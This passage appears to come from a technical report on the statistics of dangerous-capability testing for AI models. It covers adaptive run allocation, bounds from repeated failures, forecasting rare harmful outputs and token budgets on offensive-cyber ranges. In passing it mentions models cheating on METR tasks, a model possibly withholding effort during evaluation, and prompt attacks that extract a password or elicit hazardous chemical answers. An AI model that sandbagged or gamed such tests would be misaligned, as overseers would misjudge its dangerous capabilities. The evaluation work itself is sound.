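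In one comparison, results on AISI's expert tasks were a fair guide to results on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, and each completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. On FrontierCyber, results on easy and hard challenges were not a good guide to results in the hardest category, called "elite". Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any elite challenge. These comparisons are between models, and there is less evidence on whether easier tasks correctly rank configurations of one model.

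Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which also shows that it is difficult to know which tasks are easier for a model. Irregular estimates difficulty before each run and adjusts the estimate afterwards based on the solutions and partial progress it observes, according to its report *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

An easier task is most misleading when it rewards a different skill from the full task. A scaffold that makes the model work quickly and stop early may do best on one-hour tasks and be useless on one that takes two days. To reduce this risk, testers can take tasks that the model sometimes completes and check whether the configurations that do best on the easier version also do best on the full one.

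### After the first success

After the first run that passes, the tester has to confirm that the pass is genuine, because cheating can greatly change the result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours when it counted attempts at cheating as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

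If the success is genuine, the search for the maximum is over. The tester then needs to find out how often the success recurs and which configuration makes it most likely, which is best-arm identification. In the two-arm example with an equal split, the first success has an 83% chance of coming from the better arm, so the tester should start with the arm that produced it but keep testing the other. Irregular already reports its FrontierCyber results this way, giving the success rate of the best-performing scaffold.

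The tester should start a new count for this. Someone who stops at the first success, after $N$ runs, might estimate the success rate as $1/N$. For a true rate $p$, the average of that estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \frac{p}{1-p}\ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

When $p$ is 0.5%, this is 2.7%, more than five times too high, because a lucky early success greatly raises the estimate.

New runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate unless there are many of them. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and one succeeded in three of ten attempts and the other in six of ten. The 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so luck could explain the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy are more informative, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100%.

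Rare successes take many more runs to measure. Estimating a rate of 0.5% to within half its value takes about 3,000 runs. The record of the first success can reduce this number, because the tester can restart the model from points it reached by itself, as Højmark and colleagues did with successful partial runs. If the task has four equally hard steps, about 170 runs from each starting point, or 680 shorter runs in total, give similar precision. This estimate covers only the route the model took in the first success, so it will be too low if the model can also succeed by other routes.

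## If the search finds nothing dangerous, what does that show?

A developer may want to cite a search that found nothing dangerous as evidence that a model is safe to release. The strength of that evidence depends on how many runs failed and which configurations the testers tried.

Low extreme regret doesn't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because it compares the search with a single-arm oracle that chooses from the tester's own list. Suppose that none of the 20 configurations on the list ever succeeds, but a prompt that nobody thought of would succeed in 40% of runs. The oracle finds nothing either, so extreme regret is zero however the runs are divided. It would also be zero if no prompt could make the model succeed. Whether the list is long enough is part of the open question of how much elicitation is enough. If the model withholds effort during testing, every configuration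 will also understate its capability, and no way of counting failures can correct for that.

### What a string of failures rules out

If a configuration has a success rate of $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

At any higher rate, the chance of at least one success would have been more than 95%. For large $n$, the bound is about $3/n$, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

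| Failures without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Now suppose that 20 configurations fail ten times each. If $\bar p$ is their average success rate, the chance that all 200 runs fail is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{20}(1-p_k)^{10} \le (1-\bar p)^{200},$$

because a geometric mean is never higher than an ordinary average. The 200 failures therefore bound the average success rate at 1.5%. But 19 of the configurations might never succeed while the other succeeds in 26% of runs. The average would then be only 1.3%, and all 200 runs would still fail about 5% of the time. For any single configuration, including the best, the bound is 26%. Bringing it down to 1% takes 299 failures of each configuration, or 5,980 in total.

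The bound on the best configuration depends on whichever one has had the fewest runs. In the earlier MaxUCB example, configuration E got only four of the first 100 runs. If none of the 100 had been dangerous, the bound for E would be 53%, and further runs of the other configurations couldn't lower it. An adaptive method that quickly drops weak-looking configurations may find a success sooner, but it leaves weaker evidence when it finds none.

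The bounds stay valid when the tester uses earlier results to choose the next run or decide when to stop. A configuration with a success rate above 26% has less than a 5% chance of failing its first ten runs, whenever those runs take place. But the runs must be independent and resemble real use, conditions that *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, attaches to these bounds. If a fault in the scaffold blocked all the model's commands, 200 failures would be no more informative than one.

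Further assumptions can make the bound much tighter. In the milestone test described earlier, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If a model has to pass all four, and its chances at each are independent of the others, these 40 failures bound its success rate on the whole task at

$$\left(1 - 0.05^{1/40}\right)^4 \approx 0.003\%.$$

Forty failures of the whole task would only give a bound of 7%. The difference comes entirely from the assumptions about the milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that audits do not test such assumptions, and that the main risk is people treating these certificates as unconditional claims of safety.

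### Zeros in published tests

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often a test would find nothing wrong with a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000. The chance is 73% with the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and 59% with the 520 prompts in AdvBench. The largest of the paper's eight test sets has 2,100 prompts and would miss the problem about 12% of the time. A clean result on that set puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the rate of harmful responses, and the paper points out that a laboratory could report this figure at no cost.

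Developers count attempts in different ways, however. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results from several companies. OpenAI's result comes from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counts challenges and makes 30 attempts at each, while Google, according to its Gemini report, allows between five and 30 attempts, depending on how complex the challenge is. An unsolved challenge could therefore have a success rate of up to 45% after five attempts, but only up to 9.5% after 30. A 0% reported without the number of attempts supports no bound, and it might be a rounded 0.4%.

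### When the attacker has more runs

Even if the upper bound on the success rate looks low, an attacker may still have a good chance of success. If the true rate equals the upper bound after $n$ failures, another $n$ runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. So 200 failures do not rule out a 95% chance of success for an attacker with 200 runs. Someone who initially thought every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would put the attacker's chance at about 50%.

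Suppose the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an attacker with $N$ runs has at most a 5% chance of success. The success rate must then be low enough that $(1-p)^N$ is at least 0.95, and the number of failures the tester needs is

$$n = N\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4\,N.$$

For an attacker with 100 runs, this requires about 5,840 failures of each configuration on the list. Few testers can do that many runs when each one takes hours.

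### Random search

The same calculation gives the rule of 59 for random search, in which a tester draws configurations at random from a range of settings instead of listing them. The chance that $T$ random samples all miss the top 5% is $0.95^T$, which first falls below 5% when $T$ is 59. For the top 1%, it takes 299 samples. The guarantee covers settings the tester never tried, as long as the draw could have selected them.

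The guarantee concerns only how the best sampled setting ranks among all possible settings, so a search can satisfy it and still miss a dangerous ability. If only one setting in 1,000 brings out that ability, all 59 samples will probably miss it. Nishihara and colleagues also note that the guarantee depends on how the tester draws the settings. Suppose a run's token budget can be anything from 1 million to 100 million, and a model succeeds only with more than 90 million. If the tester draws every budget in the range with equal probability, 59 samples have a 99.8% chance of including a large enough one. If the tester draws the budgets evenly on a logarithmic scale, as is common in machine learning, the chance falls to 74%, even though both searches satisfy the rule of 59.

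Random sampling can also help estimate what a test has missed. A classical method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of kinds of result seen exactly once. If 200 random prompts expose 30 kinds of failure, and 12 of those kinds appear only once, the chance that the next prompt exposes a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper bounds on this chance that remain valid however long the test continues. The paper checks the bounds on random samples from 4,961 recorded sessions, using the full set to calculate the true chance. This approach can't estimate what a list written by experts leaves out, because such a list isn't a random sample.

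### Finding the true maximum

With graded scores, a tester can try to bound the highest score that any listed configuration could ever produce. As described earlier, David and Shimkin do this with a known minimum probability, here written $G_*(\varepsilon)$, that a run comes within $\varepsilon$ of its configuration's ceiling. The tester doesn't need to know where the ceilings are. The chance that $n$ runs of a configuration all fall more than $U$ short of its ceiling is then at most

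$$\big(1 - G_*(U)\big)^n \le e^{-nG_*(U)}.$$

This is the calculation for a string of failures again, except that a success is now any score close to the ceiling. David and Shimkin's algorithm, Max-CB, gives each configuration a margin $U$ that satisfies $G_*(U) = L/n$, where

$$L = 6\ln\!\left[K\left(1 + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{G_*(\varepsilon)}\right)\right] + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The search adds each configuration's margin to its best score so far and runs the configuration with the highest total. It stops when that configuration's margin is below $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the best score found is then within $\varepsilon$ of the highest ceiling on the list.

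This guarantee can take many runs. Suppose there are 20 configurations with scores between 0 and 1, and at least 5% of each configuration's runs come within 0.05 of its ceiling, 10% within 0.1, and so on. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 and 95% confidence, $L$ is about 46, and Max-CB can't stop until one configuration has had more than 900 runs. An equal split gives the same guarantee with 59 runs of each configuration, or 1,180 in total, because there is then less than a 5% chance that none of the best configuration's runs comes within 0.05 of its ceiling.

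Max-CB is designed for long lists of configurations, or arms, in which only a few are good. In one of David and Shimkin's examples, one arm out of 10,000 has a much higher ceiling than the rest, and the required precision is very fine. Max-CB needs about 350 million samples, while picking arms at random needs 69 billion. If all but one of the arms share the highest ceiling, Max-CB needs 1.6 trillion samples and random picking still needs 69 billion.

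The tester's assumption about the tail also has to be right. If scores near the ceiling are only half as common as the tester assumed, the equal split's chance of missing the top 0.05 rises from 5% to 22%. In the same example, David and Shimkin's theorem then allows Max-CB a shortfall larger than the whole scale, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

For runs that only pass or fail, the assumption means that any configuration that can succeed does so in at least, say, 1% of runs. If each configuration fails all of 299 runs, the tester can then conclude with 95% confidence that none of them can succeed. Without the assumption, the failures show only that the success rates are below 1%, so the tester has to justify the assumption in some other way.

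### Testing against a threshold

A tester may only need to know whether any configuration's success rate is above some tolerable level $\gamma$. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, study the mirror image of this problem, which is whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold. Translated to the highest success rate, their result is that any test with an error probability of at most 5% needs an average of at least $2.65\,T$ runs, where

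$$T = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{d(p_{\max}, \gamma)} & \text{if the highest success rate } p_{\max} \text{ is above } \gamma, \\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{d(p_k, \gamma)} & \text{if every success rate is below } \gamma. \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ measures how easily runs can distinguish a success rate of $p$ from one of $\gamma$:

$$d(p,\gamma) = p\ln\frac{p}{\gamma} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\gamma}.$$

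The two cases differ because one configuration above the threshold settles the question, whereas showing that there is none requires examining every configuration. For 20 configurations and a threshold of 1%, the minimum number of runs is as follows.

| True situation | Minimum average number of runs |
|---|---|
| One configuration succeeds in 5% of runs | 64 |
| No configuration ever succeeds | 5,300 |
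| Every configuration succeeds in 0.5% of runs | 34,000 |

The first figure is optimistic because it allows for almost no runs of the other 19 configurations. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that even the best test must sample every arm a certain number of times before it can concentrate on one.

The best way to allocate runs therefore depends on whether any configuration is above the threshold, which the tester doesn't know yet. One standard method, *Thompson sampling*, draws a plausible success rate for each configuration at random, based on the results so far, and runs the configuration with the highest draw. It works well if some configuration is above the threshold, but otherwise it runs the safest-looking configurations too rarely. Always running the configuration with the highest upper confidence bound works less well when some configuration is above the threshold.

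Kaufmann and colleagues combine the strengths of both in *Murphy Sampling*, named after Murphy's law. It works like Thompson sampling but discards any set of draws in which every configuration is below the threshold, so it always searches as if at least one configuration were dangerous. They prove that its allocation approaches the ideal one in both cases.

They also propose a stopping rule that pools evidence from several arms. Suppose that five configurations each succeed twice in 50 runs. If the true rate were 1%, each would do at least this well about 9% of the time, so none is clearly above the 1% threshold. But all five together would get ten or more successes in 250 runs less than 0.1% of the time. The tester can conclude that at least one is above 1% without knowing which.

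### Forecasting from near misses

The threshold test and the bounds on failures treat every failure alike. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues instead measure how close each query came to succeeding by its *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to the query shows the target behaviour.

The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise with the size of the set, and the aim is to predict how far. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability $p$ to a score,

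$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the share $S$ of queries that exceed a high score $\psi$ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit the line's parameters, $a$ and $b$, to the ten highest scores from the test queries. To forecast the worst of $n$ later queries, they extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ should exceed, then convert that score back to a probability.

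For example, suppose the line shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase does the same, so the forecast is about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A tester who had tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have seen only failures.

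To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For two Claude models and their base versions, all now old, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer to each query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared these forecasts with those from a simpler method, which they call the log-normal method, that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are averaged over the different forecast lengths, and an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

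| Test queries | Average error, Gumbel-type tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

More test queries help the tail method because its ten highest scores then come from further out in the tail. The log-normal method hardly improves, since it relies mostly on ordinary queries. An average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 20. Underestimating the risk can give a developer false confidence, and the tail method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

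Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ queries draws out the harmful answer when the model responds to each query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of drawing out the answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. In forecasts from 1,000 test queries to as many as 500,000 queries, the tail method had an average error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

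Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku that allowed for other wordings of the harmful answer. They sampled at least 100 responses to each query and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

### Using forecasts to divide a budget

The same paper's experiment on choosing between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write attack prompts, described earlier, is close to an extreme bandit with two arms that cost different amounts. The budget was enough for 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku prompts, and a Sonnet prompt cost 10 to 100 times as much. For example, if the budget covers 50,000 Haiku prompts and Sonnet costs ten times as much, the tester has to decide whether the best of 50,000 Haiku prompts will beat the best of 5,000 Sonnet prompts.

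In one example, Sonnet's prompts were better than the same number of Haiku's, and its results improved faster as the number grew. Haiku was still the better choice, as forecast, because the budget paid for ten times as many of its prompts. Overall, the forecasts were right 63% of the time, modestly better than the 54% from always choosing the more frequent winner. Many of the mistakes mattered little, though, because the two options were almost equally good.

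### How well the forecasts hold up

Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model's responses. Their forecasts can therefore cover untried prompts, but only the kind that this source would produce.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability, for any prompt, that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

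They trace such errors to several causes. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The tail may also curve instead of following a straight line. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than the method assumes, and too high if the scores are approaching a ceiling. The forecasts were too high on average for several other measures that Schwarzer and Niekum computed from WildChat, including response length.

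For a safety test, the most serious cause of a wrong forecast is a rare kind of query that is missing from the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are unusually strong attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a later set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the first set contains none, the forecast line fitted to it describes only the ordinary attacks. They argue that if scores on common inputs reveal little about scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only common inputs can predict the rare scores.

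The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast is accurate, which cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. A developer could do this before release, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to judge a finished model.

Other researchers have improved the estimates that go into the forecasts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues count any response that an automated judge considers harmful, instead of one fixed sentence. Such responses can be very rare. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely response to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful response.

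To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, then weight each response to correct for the change. If a harmful response is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of a response. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another estimator that could be used in the forecasts, but it covers only single-token outputs.

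Angell and colleagues also found that innocuous rewording can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about five in a trillion to 0.15%. If success rates in capability tests are as sensitive to wording, hundreds of failures with one prompt are weak evidence of how an untested paraphrase would perform.

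*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare risks without access to the weights. Its method, RareTrap, starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, makes small changes to them and repeats. If each stage keeps the top tenth, and half the prompts reach the target after three stages, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.5, or 0.05%. With as few as 200 evaluations, RareTrap could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long responses.

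The method needs a graded measure such as length, because with pass-or-fail results every prompt in the first stage would probably score zero. The estimates also varied substantially with the prompt distribution. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe them as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

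## Does adaptive allocation find more than an equal split on a realistic budget?

No published experiment appears to compare adaptive allocation with an equal split in a test of dangerous capabilities. The nearest evidence comes from scheduling, machine learning and automated research. Adaptive methods usually did better in those fields, but often with far more runs than a capability test allows, or with scores that were easier to learn from.

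### Scheduling problems

Streeter and Smith tested each method on 169 scheduling problems, with 10,000 runs per problem to divide among five heuristics, so an equal split ran each heuristic 2,000 times. They defined regret as how much longer the method's best schedule was than the best one in all 50,000 stored runs, and summed it across the problems.

| Method | Total regret | Problems with no regret |
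|---|---|---|
| Threshold Ascent | 188 | 72% |
| Equal split | 345 | 56% |
| Best single heuristic | 355 | 68% |
| Cicirello and Smith's method | 609 | 54% |
| Worst single heuristic | 4,509 | 11% |

Threshold Ascent had 46% less regret than the equal split. The equal split had slightly less regret than the best single heuristic. It missed the best schedule on more problems (about 75, compared with about 55 for the heuristic), but its average loss per miss was smaller (roughly 4.6, compared with 6.5). Picking a heuristic at random would have given an expected total regret of about 2,100.

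Cicirello and Smith's method did worse than the equal split because it settled on one heuristic too early. Streeter and Smith found that it usually did so after at most 10 to 20 runs of each heuristic. Threshold Ascent was slower to rule out heuristics. On one problem, it kept sampling some that a person might have dismissed as obviously worse, but it still gave most of its runs to the best one.

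These problems resemble a capability test with partial scores, since each run gives a graded result and only the best counts, but the budget is very different. A 200-run test of eight configurations can spend only about 10 to 20 runs per configuration on exploration, and in this experiment that was too few to justify committing to one.

### Machine-learning benchmarks

*Put CASH on Bandits* tested MaxUCB and competing algorithms with a more realistic number of runs. On each of four benchmarks, each algorithm divided 200 or 250 runs among four to seven types of machine-learning model. Each benchmark covered between 10 and 200 datasets.

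On three of the benchmarks, the paper also counts how often each method beat a *combined search*, which treats the type of model as another setting to choose. Of the three combined searches, one chose all its settings at random and two used Bayesian optimisation, which picks new settings based on earlier results.

| Benchmark | Combined search | Datasets | MaxUCB wins | QoMax-SDA wins | Max-Median wins | Ordinary UCB wins |
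|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo | Random | 200 | 186 | 172 | 126 | 135 |
| TabRepoRaw | Bayesian | 30 | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| YaHPOGym | Bayesian | 103 | 64 | 59 | 52 | 62 |

The main comparison doesn't include an equal split, but the random search in the first row is close to one if it picks each type of model with equal probability, which gives the seven types about 29 runs each. MaxUCB beat this search on 93% of the datasets, and the weakest bandit method in the table beat it on 63%.

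These counts measure how often a method won, not by how much. Two average results counted as a tie only if they were within a hundred-millionth of each other, so some wins may have been tiny. The scores also clustered near their ceilings, which limits how much extra runs can add. If the best type's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, its expected best score would be 0.967 after 29 runs and 0.993 after 150.

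The exploration setting mattered too. Low values of MaxUCB's $\alpha$ did well with small budgets, while higher values gave better final results.

The best method can also change with the budget. *In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines* (Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger, 2025) compares MaxUCB with a newer method, PS-PFN, which uses a neural network trained in advance on artificial search histories to predict how high each arm's best score will rise. PS-PFN was ahead of MaxUCB on 26 of the 30 TabRepoRaw datasets after a third of the budget, but on only 11 by the end. On the other two benchmarks, PS-PFN was still ahead on more datasets at the end, but MaxUCB had the lower average loss on all three benchmarks.

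A capability test with seven or eight configurations and 200 runs would be about the same size as these experiments, but its early scores may be less informative. A few runs of a machine-learning model are usually enough to estimate roughly how good it can get, whereas a configuration in a hard cyberattack test may fail dozens of times before it succeeds.

### Research agents

The runs in Yu and colleagues' PrimeScientist experiments look more like those of a capability test. In each run, an AI agent writes code, carries out experiments and analyses the results, and a whole search typically has room for only 10 to 15 runs. The system chooses which research plan to develop next with a probability proportional to

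$$Q^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{r},\, 10\right),$$

where $Q$ is the average result of that branch of plans and $r$ is the fraction of the token budget that remains. Suppose one branch averages 0.6 and another 0.4. At the start, the odds of choosing the better branch are 1.5 to 1. With half the budget left they are 2.25 to 1, and with a tenth left they are about 58 to 1.

Yu and colleagues tested this rule against three alternatives on eight tasks, keeping the rest of the system the same. Each search used GPT-5 with a budget of 1.5 million tokens. The average best score was 0.598 with the adaptive rule, 0.563 when the system always chose the branch with the highest average, 0.551 with a standard bandit rule called UCT, and 0.546 with random choice. Random choice is the closest to an equal split, although the system still dropped plans that scored poorly.

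Each figure comes from a single search per task. The adaptive rule did better than random choice on five tasks, the same on one and worse on two. Three tasks account for the whole difference in the averages, because the gains and losses on the other five cancel out.

A second experiment used GPT-5-mini with a million tokens per search, and repeated the adaptive searches three times and the others twice. Over six tasks, the adaptive rule averaged 0.537 and random choice averaged 0.502. Almost all of this gap came from one task, speeding up a database, where the adaptive rule scored 0.583 and random choice scored 0.369. Both rules averaged 0.528 over the other five tasks.

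Planning also uses tokens, and in one breakdown, writing and revising plans took 38% of them. On the database task, Yu and colleagues also compared PrimeScientist with a simpler agent that keeps refining its current solution. PrimeScientist scored lower with 250,000 tokens (0.42 against 0.52) and slightly higher with a million (0.57 against 0.54). A capability test that chooses from a fixed list would avoid most of this extra token use, because a bandit algorithm's own calculations take hardly any compute.

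These results are compatible with a modest benefit from adaptive allocation, but they cover too few searches to establish one. Jones and colleagues found a modest benefit in the one direct test on a safety problem, where they used forecasts to choose between two prompt-writing models.

### Runs required and runs available

Methods with strong guarantees often need more runs than a capability test can provide. For a budget of $T$ runs, QoMax-ETC uses about $(\ln T)^3$ exploratory runs per configuration with the settings Baudry and colleagues recommend. The totals for eight configurations are as follows.

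| Budget | Exploratory runs for eight configurations | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,600 | 264% |
| 5,000 | 4,900 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 6,250 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 12,200 | 12% |

If the budget is below about 4,900 runs, the exploration phase alone exceeds it. Baudry and colleagues tested their methods with budgets of 1,000 to 50,000 runs, but on artificial scores, which take almost no compute to generate. They also found that QoMax-ETC's performance can vary significantly with the number and size of the batches, so a tester who shrinks both can't expect similar results.

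*Put CASH on Bandits* lists much smaller settings for QoMax-ETC, with four batches of three runs for each type of model. Eight configurations would then need only 96 exploratory runs. But Baudry and colleagues define the "median" of four batches as the second-lowest value when each batch's best score is ranked. Rare high scores would therefore affect it only if they appeared in at least three of the four batches.

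Tests on cyber ranges have far fewer runs. In a joint assessment, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 ten attempts at the range The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the range once, while the most capable models had completed it in six or seven of ten attempts. The ten attempts could use up to a billion tokens in total, whereas the 2,600 exploratory runs in the first row of the table could use about 260 billion at the same limit per run.

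Ten attempts are too few to explore eight configurations. Suppose one of the eight succeeds in 10% of runs and the others never do. Ten runs of the right configuration would have a 65% chance of at least one success, but with an equal split the chance is about 12%, because the right configuration gets one or two runs. If it instead succeeded in 60% of runs, a single run would probably succeed, and a tester who had found it would have little need for a bandit. With so few runs, testers do better to use cheaper tasks to choose one or two configurations, provided that those tasks require the same skills.

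Graded scores make the problem easier. AISI's runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, about ten in all, ranged from 11 to 22 steps, so the standard deviation was probably around 3.5 steps. If two configurations vary this much and their averages differ by two steps, about 17 runs of each are enough to pick the one with the higher average 95% of the time. If the averages differ by five steps, three runs of each are enough. A tester with 200 runs can therefore detect large differences in typical progress, but the configuration that usually gets furthest may not be the one most likely to finish.

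### Longer runs or more runs

A tester with a fixed number of tokens also has to decide how long each run should be. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a study in which AISI raised its usual test limit to 50 million tokens per run, and the security company Irregular raised its limit to 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the agent's work. They found recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allow. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

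The success rates AISI measured rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token limit doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that has a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If the rate rises evenly with each doubling between those two points, a tester with 50 million tokens for one task has these options.

| Number of runs | Token limit per run | Success rate per run | Chance of at least one success | Tokens per success |
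|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 million | 5% | 72% | 40 million |
| 10 | 5 million | 12% | 73% | 41 million |
| 5 | 10 million | 17.5% | 62% | 57 million |
| 2 | 25 million | 25% | 43% | 102 million |
| 1 | 50 million | 30% | 30% | 167 million |

The long run has by far the highest success rate, but the short runs are more likely to produce at least one success between them. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, have the same chance of success and use all their tokens.

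However, AISI's measured success rates are averages over many tasks. Suppose the 5% means that the model always solves one task in 20 within 2 million tokens and never solves the others that quickly. Then repeating the short runs would not solve any more tasks. For a task that the model can solve only after 10 million tokens, the first three rows of the table would all have a 0% chance of success. In the example, the single long run is better if a short run's success rate on the specific task is below about 1.4%.

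Longer runs clearly helped in another of AISI's tests. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI expects performance on The Last Ones to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

Irregular proposes choosing a token limit by calculating the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the limit is so low that runs rarely succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants successes as cheaply as possible. Choosing it this way uses the same comparison as Weitzman's rule for runs that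 pass or fail, with the token limit treated as part of the configuration.

A tester can estimate much of this curve from a few long runs by recording when each one succeeded. A run that succeeded after 8 million tokens would also have succeeded with a limit of 10 million, unless the model behaves differently when it knows its limit. For some older models, AISI's results on The Last Ones are averages of about 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. This gives more precise results for short runs while still testing long ones.

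Stopping runs that fall behind would save more tokens, but it may cut off the best run, because early progress can be a poor predictor of how far a run will get. In a later test on The Last Ones, AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so a tester comparing the two at that point could not have known which would get further.

The same trade-off arises when configurations differ in price. Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger estimate how many more runs of each arm the remaining budget would buy, then predict the best score it would reach in those runs. With $400 left, for example, a tester would compare the predicted best score after 40 more runs of a $10 configuration with the predicted best score after eight more runs of a $50 one. This adjustment let their methods complete 3% to 17% more runs but didn't consistently improve the results,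 because the cheaper arms were sometimes worse.

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so 200 runs would cost about $2,000. Based on Constantin's median figures for GPT-6.2 Astra on the harder Zero Energy range, 200 runs would cost about $34,000 and take about four months if the tester did them one after another.

### A plan for 200 runs

The following plan is an untested illustration. Suppose a tester has 200 runs, eight configurations that cost the same per run, and a cyber range with 32 steps. A run's score is the number of steps it completes.

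1. *Minimum share.* The tester runs every configuration ten times, which takes 80 runs.
2. *Rising threshold.* The tester uses the next 90 runs in three batches of 30. Before each batch, they raise the threshold until fewer than ten of the scores so far exceed it. They then rank the configurations by the share of their runs above the threshold, and give 15 runs to the first, ten to the second and five to the third.
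3. *Reserve.* The tester keeps the last 30 runs to rerun the winning configuration.

The threshold works as in Threshold Ascent, but fixed shares replace that algorithm's uncertainty bonus because, with only 200 runs, the bonus would outweigh the observed results.

With invented results, the second stage might go like this.

| Runs so far | Threshold | Runs above the threshold | Next 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
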